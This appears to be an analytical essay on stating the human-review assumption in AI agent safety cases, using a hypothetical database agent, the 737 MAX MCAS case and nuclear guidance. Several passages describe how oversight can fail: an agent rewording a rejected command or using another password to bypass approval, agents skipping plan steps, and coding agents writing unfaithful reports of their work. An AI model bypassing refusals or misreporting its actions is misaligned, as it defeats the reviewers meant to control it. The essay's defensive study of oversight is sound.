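# Making the assumption of human review explicit in safety arguments for AI agents

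## Safety arguments, AI agents and premises left unstated

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Some industries have used safety cases for many years, and *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) describes how they are produced. An organisation assesses the hazards of its system, chooses and implements controls against them, and then documents the hazards, the controls and the evidence that the controls are adequate. An assessor reads the document and decides whether it is good enough. AI developers have recently begun to write safety cases for their models. Some of these cases concern AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions, often many in a row, towards a goal.

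An argument that an AI agent is safe may hold only if a person reviews the agent's actions and stops the harmful ones. Authors do not always state this assumption. When they leave it out, nobody is responsible for checking whether the person is really there and could tell a harmful action from a harmless one. The argument can then fail even though every statement in it is true.

### What holds an assurance case together

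An assurance case has a main claim about the system at the top. Supporting claims give reasons to believe it, and those may need support of their own, until the chain reaches evidence such as a test report or an inspection record. Each step from supporting claims to the claim above them is an inference, in which the author asserts that the supporting claims, if true, are enough to establish the upper one.

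SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by members of a British club for safety engineers, gives a small example about an industrial press. The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in one named plant. The supporting claim is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. A reader unfamiliar with presses cannot see how the second claim supports the first, and the standard calls this kind of gap a "leap of faith". To close it, the standard adds an intermediate claim that the design sufficiently mitigates the hazard of the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands, and a note that the argument works by addressing every identified operating hazard. These additions make the cage's purpose explicit, so an assessor can ask, for example, whether trapped hands are the only hazard.

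Real safety cases are much bigger. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, says they typically run to thousands of pages of documents, diagrams, analyses and tests. He also cites Greenwell and colleagues, who examined three industrial safety cases and found logical fallacies in all three. Two people examined each case, and they differed considerably in the flaws they spotted.

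The words "in one named plant" matter because SCSC defines an assurance case as an argument about how a system will operate "for a defined application in a defined environment". SCSC also warns that evidence may concern a different version of the system or depend on assumptions that no longer hold. If the press moves to a plant where fitters take the cage off to clear jams, the old inspection record is still accurate, but it provides almost no evidence that the press is safe there.

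Software can be moved to new surroundings far more easily than a machine such as a press. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. Its claim about code checking covers only one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until the company has repeated its checks. The draft started from a safety case that Google DeepMind published for the underlying model, one step of which assumed that human oversight works as well on AI systems as it does on people. Barrett and colleagues withdrew that step because they had no evidence for it and because "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment",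 so buying the model would not give RobotCorp Google DeepMind's staff and procedures.

### Hidden premises and warrants

A hidden premise is a statement that an argument needs but does not contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, a survey of the study of everyday reasoning, gives the example of arguing that George cannot be the murderer because the murderer was very strong. This works only if George is not very strong, which the argument does not state. Anyone assessing the argument has to weigh that missing premise as carefully as the stated one, because the argument fails if either is false.

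Most unstated premises are harmless. W. W. Norton's *Implicit Premises*, part of a logic textbook, points out that if Sally cannot come hiking because she has a broken leg, it would be tedious to add that people with broken legs cannot hike. An unstated premise is a problem when it is the controversial one. "Bungee-jumping is dangerous, so there ought to be a law against it" sounds more convincing than it should because it leaves out the premise that governments should ban dangerous things.

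Safety arguments can also leave premises unstated. Rushby translated a short prose argument for a control system's safety into the language of a proof checker. The original addressed three hazards one by one, and to conclude that the system was safe, he had to add the premise that there were no others. He notes that justifying this premise would be a major part of any real safety case, and the proof checker cannot help with it. The translation also exposed a paragraph about software development standards that did not properly connect to the rest of the argument. A human reader can overlook both the missing premise and the disconnected paragraph.

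In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called what bridges the gap a warrant, meaning a general rule that lets a person draw a certain kind of conclusion from a certain kind of data. The data are the facts the person appeals to. In his stock example, the claim is that a man called Harry is a British subject, the data are that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant, usually left unspoken, is that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions, which Toulmin called conditions of rebuttal. For example, Harry may have changed his nationality. Toulmin's account of argument heavily influenced the early development of the notation that the SCSC standard defines.

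Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, distinguishes warrants from hidden premises. A premise is something a person argues from, while a warrant is a general rule the person argues by, so a warrant about people from Bermuda covers Jane and Sarah as well as Harry. People who look for *the* missing premise assume that there is exactly one, but several different rules could usually license the same step, so it is more useful to ask whether any of them is well established. The Stanford Encyclopedia draws the distinction less strictly and treats implicit premises as supplying the warrant. Both ideas are useful in safety arguments. A general rule such as "equipment that has worked for a year will probably go on working" is a warrant. That a particular person is checking a particular machine is an ordinary fact that can stop being true at any time, so it makes more sense to call it a premise.

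A stated premise can still be unsupported or false. Suppose someone adds to the argument about George the premise that he is not very strong. If nobody has ever seen him lift anything, the premise is unsupported, and the remedy is to find evidence. If he moves pianos for a living, the premise is false, and rewording the argument won't fix it. An unstated premise can have the same faults, but they are harder to catch because there is no sentence to object to. SCSC has assessors look for missing elements before they criticise an argument's strength, partly because an argument can look weak when its author has merely left something out.

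A safety case can state an assumption without supporting it, as Google DeepMind's published case on scheming shows. Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers do not share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the case's assumption about human oversight as "load-bearing", and the standard of oversight behind it as "asserted, not demonstrated".

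### AI agents and where a reviewer can stand

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, singles out one difference between agents and earlier generative AI: agents can act directly on the systems they connect to. For example, an agent with the password to a database may change it, whereas a chatbot can only give bad advice about it.

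The usual reassurance that there is a "human in the loop" means very little without specifying where in the loop the human is. The reviewer, the person assumed to check the agent's actions, may approve an action beforehand, watch it happen, or inspect the result afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, divides these positions more finely and observes that the reviewer's information, workload and delay differ from one position to another.

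Approval beforehand can in principle prevent any error, but only if the reviewer sees the part that is wrong. According to the survey, a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command. For example, a user could reasonably approve a plan to "remove duplicate customer records" without seeing that the filter in the command wrongly matches half the customers.

A person watching an action as it happens can stop it only if it is slow enough. They can interrupt a job that runs for an hour, but have no real chance of stopping a deletion that takes a second. Barrett and colleagues list an AI acting faster than oversight can respond as one of the unresolved doubts about their own case, and rate its severity as high.

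Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards suits harm that can be undone. It can also reveal a bad habit before it causes serious damage. But if the agent deletes data that has no backup, reviewers can only establish what happened.

### The database agent

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to maintain a customer database. The agent takes 400 actions a day, 20 of which can alter or delete live data. (All figures about this company, here and later, are invented.) The company's safety case makes one top-level claim, that the agent will not cause unrecoverable loss of customer data. The evidence is that the agent passed a set of tests and then worked on the live database for a year without any such loss.

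During that year an engineer approved every live change before it took effect, but the argument omits this step. At 20 changes a day, including weekends, the engineer would have given 7,300 approvals.

Two very different years could have produced the same record of zero losses. In one, the agent proposed 7,300 harmless changes, and the engineer's review made no difference. In the other, the agent also proposed a dozen changes that would have permanently wiped customer accounts, and the engineer rejected them. The company observed the agent and the engineer together, but the top claim is about the agent alone. A count of refusals would help to tell the two years apart, though not completely, since an engineer who approves everything without reading it would record zero refusals, just as one reviewing a flawless agent would.

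Suppose the company lets the agent apply its own changes from next month. Every sentence in the safety case is still true, since the agent did pass the tests and the year did go by without a loss. But the support for the top claim is now much weaker, and the only thing that has changed is a fact the safety case never stated. This is good evidence that the argument depended on that fact.

The tests might support the claim by themselves if they ran without an engineer and covered every situation likely to arise in the live database. But then the company would have to show that they met both conditions, and the year of live operation, which is probably what persuaded people, would add little.

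The Norton textbook gives two rules for supplying an unstated premise: it should narrow the gap between premise and conclusion, and it should not commit the author to more than is necessary. The premise that fits here is the human-review premise, which makes at least two claims, that a person will go on checking each of the 20 live changes and that this person will stop the harmful ones. "The agent never proposes a destructive change" would also close the gap, but it is a very strong claim and nothing in the case supports it. "A person checks all 400 actions" is more than the argument needs, because 380 of them cannot touch live data. That assumes the company has sorted the actions correctly, which the case also does not establish.

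In Toulmin's terms, the warrant is something like "an agent that has run for a year without losing data will generally go on that way". It has an exception for changes in that year's conditions, which include the engineer's work. An assessor could audit both pieces of evidence carefully and still miss this exception. Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, distinguishes assumptions that lie behind a stated premise from assumptions that fill the gap between the premises and the conclusion. The assumption that the engineer's work will continue is of the second kind. Last year's record is accurate, so checking its accuracy will not reveal this assumption.

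Three techniques from safety engineering can make a premise like this explicit. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents an argument as linked nodes, some of them reserved for the assumptions and context on which a claim depends. Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by listing specific reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and removing them one by one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control and examines everything that controls a system, including the engineer who approves an agent's actions.

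## What it means to claim that a person checks an agent's actions

The database company's safety case depends on the premise that an engineer will keep checking each live change and will stop the harmful ones. This premise can fail in several ways. The engineer might never receive a change, or might receive it a minute after it ran. They might approve a harmful change because the screen left out the relevant detail, or they might reject it and the rejection might have no effect. Ruling out one of these failures does not rule out the others, so the safety case has to support each part of the premise separately.

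The usual phrase, "human in the loop", hides these differences. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that it is "not a binary safeguard" and lists seven things the human might be doing: setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring a stream of activity, intervening while the agent works, inspecting the result or investigating an incident. If the company moved the engineer from confirming transactions to investigating incidents, it could still truthfully report a human in the loop. Google DeepMind's case on scheming was similarly vague. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, it did not adequately specify what its oversight consisted of in operational terms.

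### The parts of the premise

For the premise to hold for a given harmful action, six things have to be true:

1. The action reaches a person.
2. It reaches them before it takes effect.
3. The person sees the information that matters.
4. The person has the skill, time and attention to judge it.
5. The person may refuse.
6. The refusal works.

The company can check whether changes reach the engineer by comparing the database's own log with the list of approval requests. Any change without a request bypassed the engineer. One possible reason is a standing approval. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy. A user's approval of a shell command can be permanent for that command or project, so later uses run without anyone reviewing them. CodeBuddy partly makes up for this by asking again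 when an approved type of command looks suspicious, for example when a command that normally fetches documentation also writes an unexpected file. IMDA also advises building approvals into the surrounding system where possible, because an agent that is only instructed to ask for approval may "forget" to.

Timestamps show whether the agent asked before it acted. If it had already done something irreversible when it asked, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

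To test whether the engineer sees enough, the company could take a command it knows to be harmful and ask a competent person to judge it from the approval screen alone. In the earlier example, a command for removing duplicates had a filter that wrongly matched half the customers. An engineer who sees only "remove duplicate records" has no reason to object, but also showing the number of matching rows would make the mistake obvious. Adding everything else the agent did would probably make the screen less useful, and IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear rather than long logs and raw data.

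A reviewer can lack the skill, time or attention to check a decision properly. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that these advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override.

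In some Polish offices, managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, so even the permission to refuse was mostly nominal. EDPS gives a similar account of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff could in theory reject a notice, but management's targets rewarded volume, and many staff processed notices without proper review. EDPS's later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes the question of whether operators can halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal". It also covers whether their job description mentions overrides, but the question about reprisal is the better one.

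*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. With an agent, even a working button can be a pseudo-option, because after the engineer rejects a command, the agent may try a differently worded one that does the same thing, or find another password that needs no approval. The company can test for this by rejecting changes on a copy of the database and checking that the data stays the same until the agent finishes the job. It should also check what happens when nobody answers. IMDA recommends denying the action by default when supervisors are unreachable. If the system instead goes ahead after ten minutes of silence, it could carry out actions nobody has reviewed while the engineer is at lunch.

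Sterz and colleagues derive similar conditions from what a person needs to reduce risk, which they take to be the main aim of oversight. They hold that an overseer is effective only with enough causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive) and intentions that fit the role. The six claims cover the first three conditions but only part of the fourth. A lazy reviewer fails on attention, but one who wants the damage to happen could satisfy all six claims and still approve the harmful action. A safety case that must address sabotage by staff therefore also needs a claim about the reviewer's intentions.

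### Accountability, stop buttons and alerts

Somebody can be accountable for an agent without reviewing anything it does. Sterz and colleagues define accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. The database company's head of data might have to explain a wiped table to the board without having seen a single command. In one of IMDA's case studies, four groups share responsibility for an agent that drafts reports at the accounting firm PwC, but only the end users have the job of reviewing each draft before use.

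Accountability may make reviewers more careful, but Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may avoid overriding it if they think they could not explain themselves well. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of a worse arrangement, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to prevent it. Naming a responsible manager in a safety case therefore does not show that anyone checks the agent's actions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, likewise recommends judging oversight by its practical effectiveness and not by "the presence of a named reviewer".

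A stop button supports only the claim that a person's refusal would take effect. An engineer who is looking at another screen will not press it. The EU's AI Act, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists the ability to interrupt a high-risk AI system separately from the abilities to monitor it, interpret its output and override it.

Automated monitoring can bring an action to a person's attention, for example by raising an alert when the agent tries to open a table it has no reason to open. But review begins only when somebody reads the alert, and by then the agent may have gone on to other actions. Gaube and colleagues propose a definition of oversight that requires people both to monitor a system and to intervene when necessary. If the company cites the 50 alerts its monitor raised last month as evidence, the company still has to show who read them, how soon,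 and what those people could do about them.

### How much harm a reviewer stops

Reviewers rarely catch everything or nothing, and Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. For the human-review premise, three quantities express that degree:

**share of harmful actions stopped = coverage × recognition × effective stop**

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer before they take effect. Recognition is the share of those that the reviewer identifies as harmful, which depends on the information on the screen and on the reviewer's skill, time and attention. Effective stop is the share of recognised actions that the reviewer then stops. It falls if the reviewer lacks permission to refuse, if the refusal does not work, or if the reviewer allows the action anyway.

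Suppose, with invented values, that coverage is 0.9, recognition 0.7 and effective stop 0.95. The product is about 0.60. Out of 100 harmful proposals, 90 reach the engineer in time, the engineer recognises and refuses 63 of them, and about 60 of those refusals succeed. Of the roughly 40 that get through, 10 did not reach the engineer in time, the engineer misjudged 27, and about 3 went ahead despite a refusal.

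The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows the company what to fix. Perfect recognition would raise the result to about 0.86, perfect coverage to about 0.67, and a perfect stop mechanism only to 0.63. The stop mechanism is probably the easiest of the three to improve and to demonstrate to an assessor, but improving it would help least here.

A 0.60 chance of stopping a destructive change is poor support for a claim that the agent will not cause unrecoverable loss. If the agent proposes twelve such changes in a year and the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.60¹², or about 0.2%. Even a 50% chance of stopping all twelve would require about a 94% chance of stopping each one.

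Recognition and effective stop are each conditional on the step before, so the company has to measure each one on the kinds of actions that reach that step. If it tests the engineer only on commands that delete the entire database, it will get a high recognition rate that does not apply to a command with a subtly wrong filter.

The three quantities also affect one another. Sending the engineer all 400 of the agent's daily actions could raise coverage if the company had misclassified some dangerous ones as harmless. But it would multiply the engineer's workload by 20 and probably lower recognition. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes this danger, in which an operator sees every call the agent makes and misses the one that matters among hundreds.

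The formula leaves out harmless actions. An engineer who refuses everything would have a recognition of 1.0 but make the agent useless, so the company should report recognition together with the share of harmless changes refused. The formula also counts every harmful action equally, whether it damages one record or all of them.

### Arrangements that only partly count as review

Suppose the engineer approves the agent's plan each morning but never sees the commands. The engineer can refuse the plan before the agent acts on it, which is enough to catch a bad idea, such as deleting every customer who has been inactive for a year. But coverage is zero for a harm that appears only in a command.

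The engineer also relies on the agent to do what the plan describes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experienced developers may treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents using four language models tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch, but nothing forced the agent to follow these steps. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan, but often left out steps or took them in the wrong order.

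None of these models is a current frontier model, and the agents received their plans as instructions, so an agent might follow a plan of its own more closely. But the study measures compliance only by which phases occurred and in what order, so a run with a perfect score could still contain a disastrous command. The company would do better to make the database reject any command that goes beyond the approved plan, for example by capping the number of rows a command may delete.

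When a person checks only a sample of the agent's actions, all six claims can still hold for the sampled actions, but none holds for the rest. If the engineer checks a random one in ten of the live changes before they run, coverage is 0.1. With the other values unchanged, the engineer stops about 7% of harmful changes, and even a perfect reviewer could not stop more than 10%. Sampling is better suited to estimating how often the agent goes wrong, although it can miss rare problems. If 12 of the year's 7,300 changes are harmful, the sample has about a 28% chance of including none of them.

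The EDPS checklist gives a 10% sample as an example for auditing logs of past decisions. IMDA's guidance describes a company, Dayos, whose agent handles routine IT requests such as password resets without an engineer. A reviewer audits a selection of these requests every two weeks. Dayos lets the agent work this way only on actions that can be fully reversed, so its safety argument for these requests rests mainly on reversibility.

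The claim is harder to assess when an AI summarises each action for the reviewer. The action still reaches the reviewer in time, and they may still refuse it. A good summary may also help them understand it. For example, when CodeBuddy proposes a long command that backs up a database, it explains in plain language that the command will not modify the original. But the claim that the reviewer sees the information that matters now depends on the summary being accurate, so the safety case needs evidence that it is.

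Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that coding agents wrote about their own work. In 162 of them, or 37%, at least one claim contradicted the agent's records or went beyond what those records supported. In a separate case from the study, an agent said it had fixed a program that could not find its database tables. But its new code discarded every instruction for creating those tables, and the user found out only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

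These were reports on work already done, and many of the false claims would have been harmless, so 37% does not estimate how often a reviewer would approve a dangerous command. The example does show why an agent should not be the only source of information about its actions. An agent that wrongly believes its filter matches only duplicates will probably describe the command as removing duplicates. The company could have the database count the matching rows and show that number next to the summary.

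Next, suppose a second AI reviews every change and the engineer handles only what it flags. Every change now gets some check, but the human-review premise holds only for the flagged ones. Coverage is the share of harmful changes that the second AI flags in time. If it flags 80% of them (another invented figure), the overall result is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.53. Recognition might improve because the engineer has fewer changes to read, or get worse if most flags are false alarms. The harmful changes that the second AI misses may also be the ones the engineer is most likely to miss. Because the engineer never sees them, recognition measured only on flagged changes may overstate the engineer's ability to spot harmful changes.

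This can still be a good arrangement. The second AI might catch more problems than a tired engineer, and the company could let it block changes without asking anyone. But the safety case would then depend mostly on evidence about the second AI, and it should make that dependence explicit.

In the last arrangement, the engineer reads the log the next morning. The engineer may then have better information than anyone had beforehand, because the results are visible, but can no longer refuse the changes, because they have already run. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which can halt or override a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people watch a system over time and redesign or retrain it to prevent future harm. Reading the log the next day is mostly systemic oversight.

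The company's top claim, however, concerns *unrecoverable* loss, and a deletion is recoverable while a good backup exists. If the company keeps backups for a week, a person who reads the log each morning could find the deletion and reverse it before the loss becomes permanent. That argument is legitimate, but it needs different premises, including that the backups work and that the agent cannot delete them. It would not help if the top claim were that the agent never leaks customer data, since a backup cannot make leaked data secret again. An author who writes that review happens "before the action takes effect" should therefore specify which effect they mean, such as the deletion itself or the permanent loss of the data.

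### Why a second reviewer may add little

A company worried about missed errors may add a second reviewer. The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with a high impact on individuals. For AI systems that identify people at a distance, the European Commission's text of Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

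A safety case that counts two reviewers as two checks must also claim that they are independent, meaning that when one misses a harmful action, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it. Suppose each reviewer recognises 70% of the harmful changes that reach them, and an objection from either stops a change. If they are independent, they both miss 9% of the harmful changes (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so together they catch 91%.

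Now suppose both reviewers read the same AI-written summary, and in 20% of cases it is so misleading that neither could spot the harm. In the other 80%, each catches the harm with probability 0.875, independently of the other. Each reviewer alone still catches 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, as before. Together they catch 0.8 × (1 − 0.125 × 0.125), or about 0.79, so the second reviewer adds about 9 percentage points instead of 21. More reviewers reading the same summary could never raise the total above 0.8.

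| Share of harmful changes (invented values) | Independent reviewers | Reviewers sharing a misleading summary |
|---|---|---|
| One given reviewer catches it | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both catch it | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Exactly one catches it | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Neither catches it | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| At least one catches it | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the problem, since each scores 0.7 whether or not they share the summary. The company would have to give both the same set of known harmful changes and count how often exactly one objects. Independent reviewers would disagree on 42% of these changes, but reviewers who share the summary would disagree on only about 18%. A manager could easily mistake the lower figure for a good sign, because the reviewers seem to confirm each other's judgement.

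The most direct remedy is to give the second reviewer different information, such as the command itself and the database's own count of affected rows. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has reached one would also help. Sterz and colleagues discuss the same precaution for people who review an AI system's output, since people who see the system's answer first are more likely to notice information that agrees with it.

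## Assumed human responses in aviation and nuclear safety arguments

Decades of experience in aviation and nuclear power show that a safety argument needs more than a stated assumption about how people will respond. Boeing wrote down how it assumed 737 MAX pilots would respond, and the regulator accepted the assumption, but the pilots in two fatal accidents responded differently.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

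Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had assessed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight controls.

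The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. MCAS compensated by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. A high reading from just one of the two angle sensors could activate it, even if that sensor was faulty. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would move the stabiliser again five seconds later.

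Boeing did consider the possibility that MCAS might push the nose down when it should not. It relied on four assumptions that it used for flight control faults on all its models:

- The crew will readily recognise the fault and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- This will not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot will act immediately to relieve any heavy forces on the controls.
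- The crew will follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing also concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for one. That procedure includes using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor, which moves the stabiliser, and then trimming by hand.

These assumptions affected how safe the equipment had to be. Boeing graded hazards as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the grade determined the requirements for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time, so it graded an unwanted MCAS movement as "major", meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. That grade would have been hard to defend if Boeing had assumed a slow or confused response, because the aircraft might then crash.

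### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering simulator, with the stabiliser moving as MCAS would have moved it. The trim wheel turned, the controls grew heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing told the NTSB that it was evaluating the pilots' response regardless of what moved the stabiliser, so it did not simulate causes such as a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

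But on the accident flights, the false reading that activated MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing included none of these warnings in the simulator tests, or in the safety assessment of the stabiliser trim that the NTSB reviewed.

On the Lion Air flight, the nose-down movements came more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered them with the trim switches, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches after the second movement, and the flight data suggest they used them. By then the aircraft was out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the data suggest the electric trim was connected again, and another automatic movement pushed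 the nose down.

A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft one flight before the first accident. After several movements, the captain used the cutout switches. When the captain reconnected the trim, the problem returned almost at once, so the captain disconnected it again. The crew then trimmed by hand until they landed. Recovery was therefore possible, but the NTSB found that the crews' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed.

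The written assumption was that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and deal with it promptly and correctly. It also depended on an unwritten condition, that no other alerts would be competing for their attention. The word "continuous" may have hidden a second condition, that the movement would be uninterrupted. MCAS stopped and started again, which probably looks less like a runaway stabiliser than uninterrupted movement does. The NTSB does not make this second point, and its evidence for the first is stronger.

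NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in the announcement of the agency's recommendations that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. It also relied on preliminary accident reports. It is good evidence that the assumption was poorly tested, but it does not establish how much each factor contributed to the crashes.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. All seven would still let manufacturers rely on pilots. Two would make Boeing and other manufacturers revisit assessments that assumed an immediate, correct pilot response, and consider every alert that could accompany the fault. Where necessary, manufacturers would also change the design, procedures or training to make an unexpected response less likely and less harmful. Another asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators. The remaining four called for ways to validate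 assumptions about pilots, displays that make clear which problem to deal with first, and rules requiring the use of both.

The FAA had already tried better instructions. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered a flight manual change that described the effects of a false angle reading and told pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position. The Ethiopian crash came four months later. As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method was available for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

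### Human-based safety claims in nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators of nuclear sites to identify their assumptions about people and support each one with evidence. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, uses the term "human-based safety claims" for the human actions and procedural controls that safety depends on. To substantiate such a claim, the site operator has to show that the action is feasible and sufficiently reliable.

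Analysts search for these claims across every permitted way of running the plant, including shutdown, and every fault and accident in the safety case. They draw on fault studies, simulator data and operating experience. They look for maintenance errors that could leave safety equipment unavailable, mistakes that could start a fault, and actions that people must take once a fault has begun. ONR also wants them to consider managers, engineers and others who may never touch the equipment.

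For each procedural control, inspectors can ask what has to happen, who does it, when, where and how, including what prompts the person to start. "An engineer checks live changes" doesn't specify which engineer, how they learn that a change is waiting, or how long they have.

ONR allows a safety case to rely on an operator's action only if the operator has enough time, enough information to diagnose the fault and suitable training. Existing plants also need written procedures and assurance that people follow them. The main evidence comes from task analysis, in which an analyst divides the task into steps, works out how each could go wrong, and examines what makes the task easier or harder, such as the displays, staffing and workload. The analysis covers deliberate shortcuts as well as mistakes.

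The analyst also compares the time the steps take with the time available. Suppose someone must close a valve within 20 minutes of a fault. They need 3 minutes to notice the alarm, 6 to diagnose the fault, 5 to reach the valve and 2 to close it, which leaves a margin of 4 minutes. If another alarm occupies them for 5 minutes, they will be too late. ONR therefore has inspectors check whether the analysis accounts for time spent on other tasks, and whether it starts and stops timing at the right events.

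Task conditions can change during an accident, so ONR also looks for variations such as different alarm patterns and failed instruments. Boeing's simulator tests omitted this kind of variation. ONR has more confidence in a walkthrough of the real plant than in a tabletop exercise with drawings, and may expect a highly realistic simulation for hazardous work. It wants analysts to describe tasks as people actually do them, which may differ from the procedures. ONR also has an interface guide, *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025), and has published research on claims that depend on people working with computers.

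### Limits on credit for human action

Even a well-supported claim earns limited credit. ONR expects designers to minimise reliance on people and to justify any that remains. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, would require automatic safety systems for all fast-acting faults. On power reactors, no critical safety function should need human help for about 30 minutes after a fault, unless there is a good justification. The final version is expected in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

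There are also limits on the probabilities that can be claimed for human responses. Two operators who could each prevent an accident may fail together, like the database company's two reviewers. In an invented example, each operator fails 1 time in 1,000, but the second fails 1 time in 10 when the first has failed. The chance that both fail is then 1 in 10,000, rather than the 1 in 1,000,000 it would be if their failures were independent.

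ONR expects analysts to use conditional probabilities in such cases. It also expects a "human performance limiting value", a limit on the combined reliability of all the human actions in one accident sequence. The limit allows for shared causes of error, such as general overwork, and for errors that nobody predicted. Inspectors look harder at any claimed probability of failure below 1 in 100,000, whether for one action or several together.

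HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, warns in its *Guidance on Quantified Human Reliability Analysis* (2020) that people often use human error probabilities without sufficient justification. ONR lets analysts take a figure from a database only if they justify treating the original circumstances as similar enough to those they are analysing.

ONR is also wary of the opposite argument, that a plant would be safe enough even if people always failed. Analysts can check this by setting the probability of human error to 1. But the result depends on how good their list of possible errors is, and it may discourage the site from making improvements that would be reasonable anyway.

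ONR recommends keeping an "Operator Schedule", a list of the human actions that the safety case relies on. Each entry can record what the action protects against, the equipment and training it needs, and who is responsible for it. Anyone proposing a change to the plant can then see which claims it affects. If the database company had kept such a list, it would have included the engineer's approval of live changes, and the plan to let the agent apply its own changes would have conflicted with that entry.

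This guidance describes what a regulator expects, which is weaker evidence than a record of accidents prevented. The practice does seem able to influence a design. When ONR assessed the UK HPR1000, a proposed reactor, it concluded that the designers' work on human factors had led to several improvements. But a list of human actions helps only if somebody consults it before changing the plant, and ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes an effort to make safety cases practical documents that sites use again, instead of documents written mainly to satisfy the regulator.

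### How premises about people escape scrutiny

Designers can carry over an assumption about human responses from an earlier design. The 737 MAX was derived from an earlier 737, and MCAS extended an existing trim function. In 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS so that it would also work at lower speeds. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator, and the grades stayed the same. A long history makes an assumption about people look well tested, but the assumption may have held only because of features that the new design lacks. The database company could make this mistake if it replaced the agent's model and kept the engineer's approval step without checking whether the new model's commands are harder to understand.

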